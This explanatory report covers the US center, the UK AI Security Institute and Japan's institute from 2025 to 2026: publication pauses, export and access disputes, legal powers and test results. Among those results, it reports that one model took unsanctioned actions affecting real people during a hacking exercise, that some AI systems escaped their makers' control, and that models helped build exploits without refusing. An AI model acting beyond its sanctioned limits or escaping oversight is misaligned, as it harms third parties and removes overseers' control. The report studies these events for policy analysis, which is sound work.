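The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release, but by then the center had already done more than 40 evaluations. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials had complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal also reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, though it would continue testing internally.

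The pause was not complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July, so the center must have finished it later. The testers judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with openly available weights (the learned numbers that make it work) when it came out in June. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, an American model six months older. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, a much better result than DeepSeek's the year before. But on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, it never refused to help.

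On 23 July the center and the UK institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small and poorly protected systems.

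Both reports were about Chinese models, a subject the White House had assigned to the center in the AI Action Plan. The pause may therefore have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have granted exceptions, but the administration hasn't explained.

Members of both parties objected to the halt in publishing. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the center had warned American businesses about unsafe models through its work on DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Members of Congress asked more questions in August.

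In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint was about the whole department, not the center in particular, but it suggests that Congress had little chance of learning from the department what the center no longer published.

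### Who decides on a release

In the summer of 2026 the administration began to influence who could use new American models. It did so in several ways, none of which visibly involved the center's tests.

The government used its legal power most clearly on 12 June, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, using its authority over exports of sensitive technology. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Mythos returned on a limited basis after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had made significant progress.

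The administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model release. The company released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such limits departed from the pro-innovation strategy the president had set out a year earlier.

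In July, CNBC reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) that the government had gone further. Anthropic and OpenAI now needed its approval, through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, for the lists of partners who got early access to their powerful models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that. The White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would see the rules for vetting models.

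The center therefore still has no regulatory powers in law. The bureau that acted against Anthropic is a separate office, and its legal powers come from export controls. Gold Eagle falls somewhere between having legal powers and having none. The White House described approval as optional, but companies needed it if CNBC's sources are right.

The June order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, and the Brennan Center notes that developers could apparently then release it over official objections. But a company might hesitate to do so after seeing what happened to Anthropic. By mid-2026, a real threat of enforcement backed voluntary access in the United States, but officials acted case by case, without published criteria that a company could check in advance.

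This also weakens the argument that companies can be open with an institute because it cannot punish them. The center cannot punish companies, but a bureau in the same department can, and the 2025 statement named that bureau as one of the center's partners. No evidence has emerged that companies withheld anything from the testers as a result, but the latest agreements date from May, before the order against Anthropic.

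In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, the administration returned to voluntary promises. Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The pact gave the center no new legal power, and without a monitoring plan it was unclear whether the center would have any part in it.

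### "Super intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump uses the term for artificial intelligence in general. Agencies changed their wording to match. NASA put a notice about the order on *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), an explainer on its website, and NIST's general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence*. Following this change, the center had by late October become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that gives little indication of what it tests.

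The first product to appear under that name was DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI released on 28 October. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, developed it with the center under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. DualChem has 600 questions, selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level training. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could help make a useful substance or a dangerous one.

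Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, and contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models showed no tendency to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Even when a model identified that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered.

Scale wanted to know how much "uplift" a model gives a novice, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. Accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, since a novice may fail to carry out a correct procedure. Scale has kept the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training, which makes the scores more trustworthy. Scale also has an interest in the work, and its head of policy said the company could easily build more such tests for the government.

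The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously, the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still belonged to the Commerce Department, and Raman was still its acting director. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics feared that political officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needed. It received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget and the same as in 2024, although it now had agreements with more companies. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that at least one company it tests did not see it as a threat.

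The record so far gives more support to the critics. Officials close to the president stopped the center's public reports in June, before the new arrangement came to light. The center may become more prominent, especially after the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, but nobody has reported new funding. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The more immediate danger is that an official will withhold accurate results from everyone outside government. Araujo and colleagues worried mainly about capture by industry, but a body can resist that and still depend on its political superiors.

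### Obernolte's bill

A bill proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would give the center a basis in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

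Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget and promised to work on the figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

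The bill is also tied to a wider, more contentious framework that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted. The framework would write the center into law, add provisions on the safety of frontier models and override many state AI laws.

In November the center was still using the name CAISSI and receiving $10 million a year, which suggests that the bill had not become law. Enacting it would make it harder for a future administration to close the center, but would not prevent another halt to publication unless Congress also required the center to publish its findings.

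## The UK and Japan institutes and the international network since 2025

Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, and changed less of its work. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) linked the new name to serious risks "with security implications" in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, giving as examples chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which his department handled through other programmes. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

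Kyle told Parliament that the name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is mostly fair, since the UK Government's founding paper of 2023 already covered both safety and security, along with open-source systems. The AI Security Institute now lists its concerns as cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and only criminal misuse is clearly new. Its research still includes alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and control (how people can oversee systems that don't). Kyle's letter also still mentioned possible risks from the models themselves, which the American statement of June 2025 omitted.

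AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. In his letter, Kyle mentions the laboratory only as a partner in assessing what models can do in science, so the criticism went beyond the evidence available at the time.

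### Staff, money and place in government

The UK institute has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. The Associated Press's comparison with the US center implies a budget of about $80 million a year. The autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes this as money for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without giving the institute's share.

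It is unclear which department the institute belongs to. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Narayan, who speaks for it in Parliament, sits in both the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office issued his September statement on the institute's work and led its October press release. Political responsibility has therefore moved to the centre of government, and the website is probably out of date, although none of these documents records a formal transfer.

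The institute is closer to ministers but no quicker to answer Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to the institute's director that it had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne, 2026). The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### What the tests have found

The AI Security Institute has continued to publish its test results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they had tried, but that the best safeguards had become much harder to break. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, at least for some kinds of malicious request.

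The result ministers cite most is about hacking. Testers keep a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The testers timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They use a model's success rate across all the tasks to calculate its "time horizon", the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

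They then fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 the testers estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* made the revised estimate public in May. By then two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had done substantially better than either trend predicted. Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the figure as a doubling "every five months" in the written statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*.

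Leaving out any single model moves the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from the research non-profit METR imply a similar 4.2 months for software tasks. The top of the scale is much less reliable. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, few of them have human timings, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure how good the best models are. The testers also limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a model could do with a higher limit.

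Models have also been tested on simulated attacks on undefended company networks, like the one Kimi K3 attempted. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. In both simulations, however, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network. The doubling rate is good evidence of how fast models are improving at such exercises, but weaker evidence of whether they could breach a well-defended network such as a bank's.

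On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a hacking exercise, in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases.

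The institute stopped the work, investigated and published what it found. It has since restricted internet access and added live monitoring. Narayan told Parliament that standard security controls and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and the similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. That is embarrassing for a government laboratory whose job is to know how dangerous these models are. Companies can also reasonably ask whether the institute's security is adequate before they hand over a model with its safeguards off.

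### Seventeen days without access

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That access began to break down three months later, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the British testers before.

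Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had reportedly told the US center in June to pause its public reports.

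A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the administration wanted to be sure US systems were safe before partners got the models. The second was "because they're American companies." The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the access British testers had until the summer, unless American reviewers had always gone first without anyone saying so.

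Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The request reportedly also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model that Anthropic had kept from the institute within a month. OpenAI's response is less certain because the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

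The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters. The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government.

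The usual figure for the interruption is 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but for Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least a month. Either way, developers released several leading models during the gap, and testing a model after release cannot help its developer fix problems before release.

The episode exposed a weakness in voluntary access that the 2024 debate had largely missed. Critics at the time worried that a company might refuse to cooperate, or that an institute might go easy on a company to stay in its favour. In September 2026 the obstacle was a foreign government with far more leverage over the companies than Britain had. A request from that government was enough, without an order, because no law required the companies to act otherwise.

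### The argument over legal powers

British ministers had been deflecting questions about the institute's powers for more than a year. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, responded to a question about whether the government would give the institute statutory powers by saying that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. These answers leave open who has authority over a frontier model before anyone uses it.

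The government's tone had changed by 23 September 2026, when Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 12 October he announced a set of measures and said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences, after two pilots that had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. It would also prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, and explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but the measures did not give the institute a right of access to models.

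Narayan opened his speech that day with the factory inspectors of 1833. He said Parliament's laws to protect child workers had achieved little until the state created an inspectorate able to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expert institutions, as he intended, but it probably helps his critics more, because the AI Security Institute, unlike the inspectors, has no law to enforce.

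On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was unusually blunt for a technical body. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

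Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The directors had called it highly uncertain whether AI could come to build more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham added that the prospect seemed to have come "a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript they are his own. He set out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. Under independent verification, outside experts would check how developers manage risks and might work inside the laboratories.

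Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about it. Burnham answered that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. His office's announcement that day was worded as requests throughout. He "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

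The institute's legal position in early December 2026 was therefore the same as in 2023. It had no regulatory powers, and none were promised in the October and November announcements. Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", without saying what the law would contain. ControlAI, a campaign group, says the government had already promised, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Even that would not guarantee access, because a law can make an institute permanent without giving it any power over companies, as Obernolte's bill would do for the US center.

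ControlAI's proposal goes well beyond access to models. It calls for a regulator that would license frontier developers and ban certain capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication. A narrower right to test models before release would address the September problem more directly, since a company could then tell the White House that British law required it to share. This right would help less against a formal American order, which Washington can issue, as it did with the June export restrictions on Anthropic. A company caught between two laws would probably obey the government of the country where it is based. The company might also delay releasing its models in Britain, or not release them there at all.

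The institute could instead depend less on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that a power to compel companies would need legislation. They suggest that the institute also help develop British firms that test AI and lead research on problems such as verification. In their view, Britain could act as an honest broker because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. This is a sensible precaution, though it would not give the institute earlier access to new models.

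### The Japan institute

Japan's institute has had no comparable dispute over access, because its main products have been guides for other people's testing. In September 2024 it published *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* and *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*. The first lists ten things to check, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. The second explains how developers and providers can plan and run attacks on their own systems. Japan's institute focuses mainly on ordinary businesses that build products on language models, whereas the UK institute concentrates on the most capable models and the worst harms they could cause.

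Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to promote AI. It set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance. Businesses have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that do not. These functions belong to the government as a whole, so the institute remained an adviser. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted its first basic plan under the law, which called for strengthening the institute.

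Japan passed a law, but its institute still has no right to demand access to a model, so Japan is a useful check on the British argument.

### The international network

The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US center as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU joined through its AI Office, which, unlike the institutes, was about to acquire regulatory powers.

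In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, to see whether separate teams would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. None of the exercises needed privileged access to unreleased models, so members with little money or influence could take part. The exercises improved testing methods more than they added to knowledge of the most advanced models.

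In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omits "Safety", which the British and American bodies had already dropped from theirs. Much of the cooperation is between pairs of institutes. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute agreed with the Australian institute to share research findings and work together on evaluation practice, and in July it published the Kimi K3 assessment with the US center. Burnham has since offered the British institute's expertise to other countries, and his government has asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.
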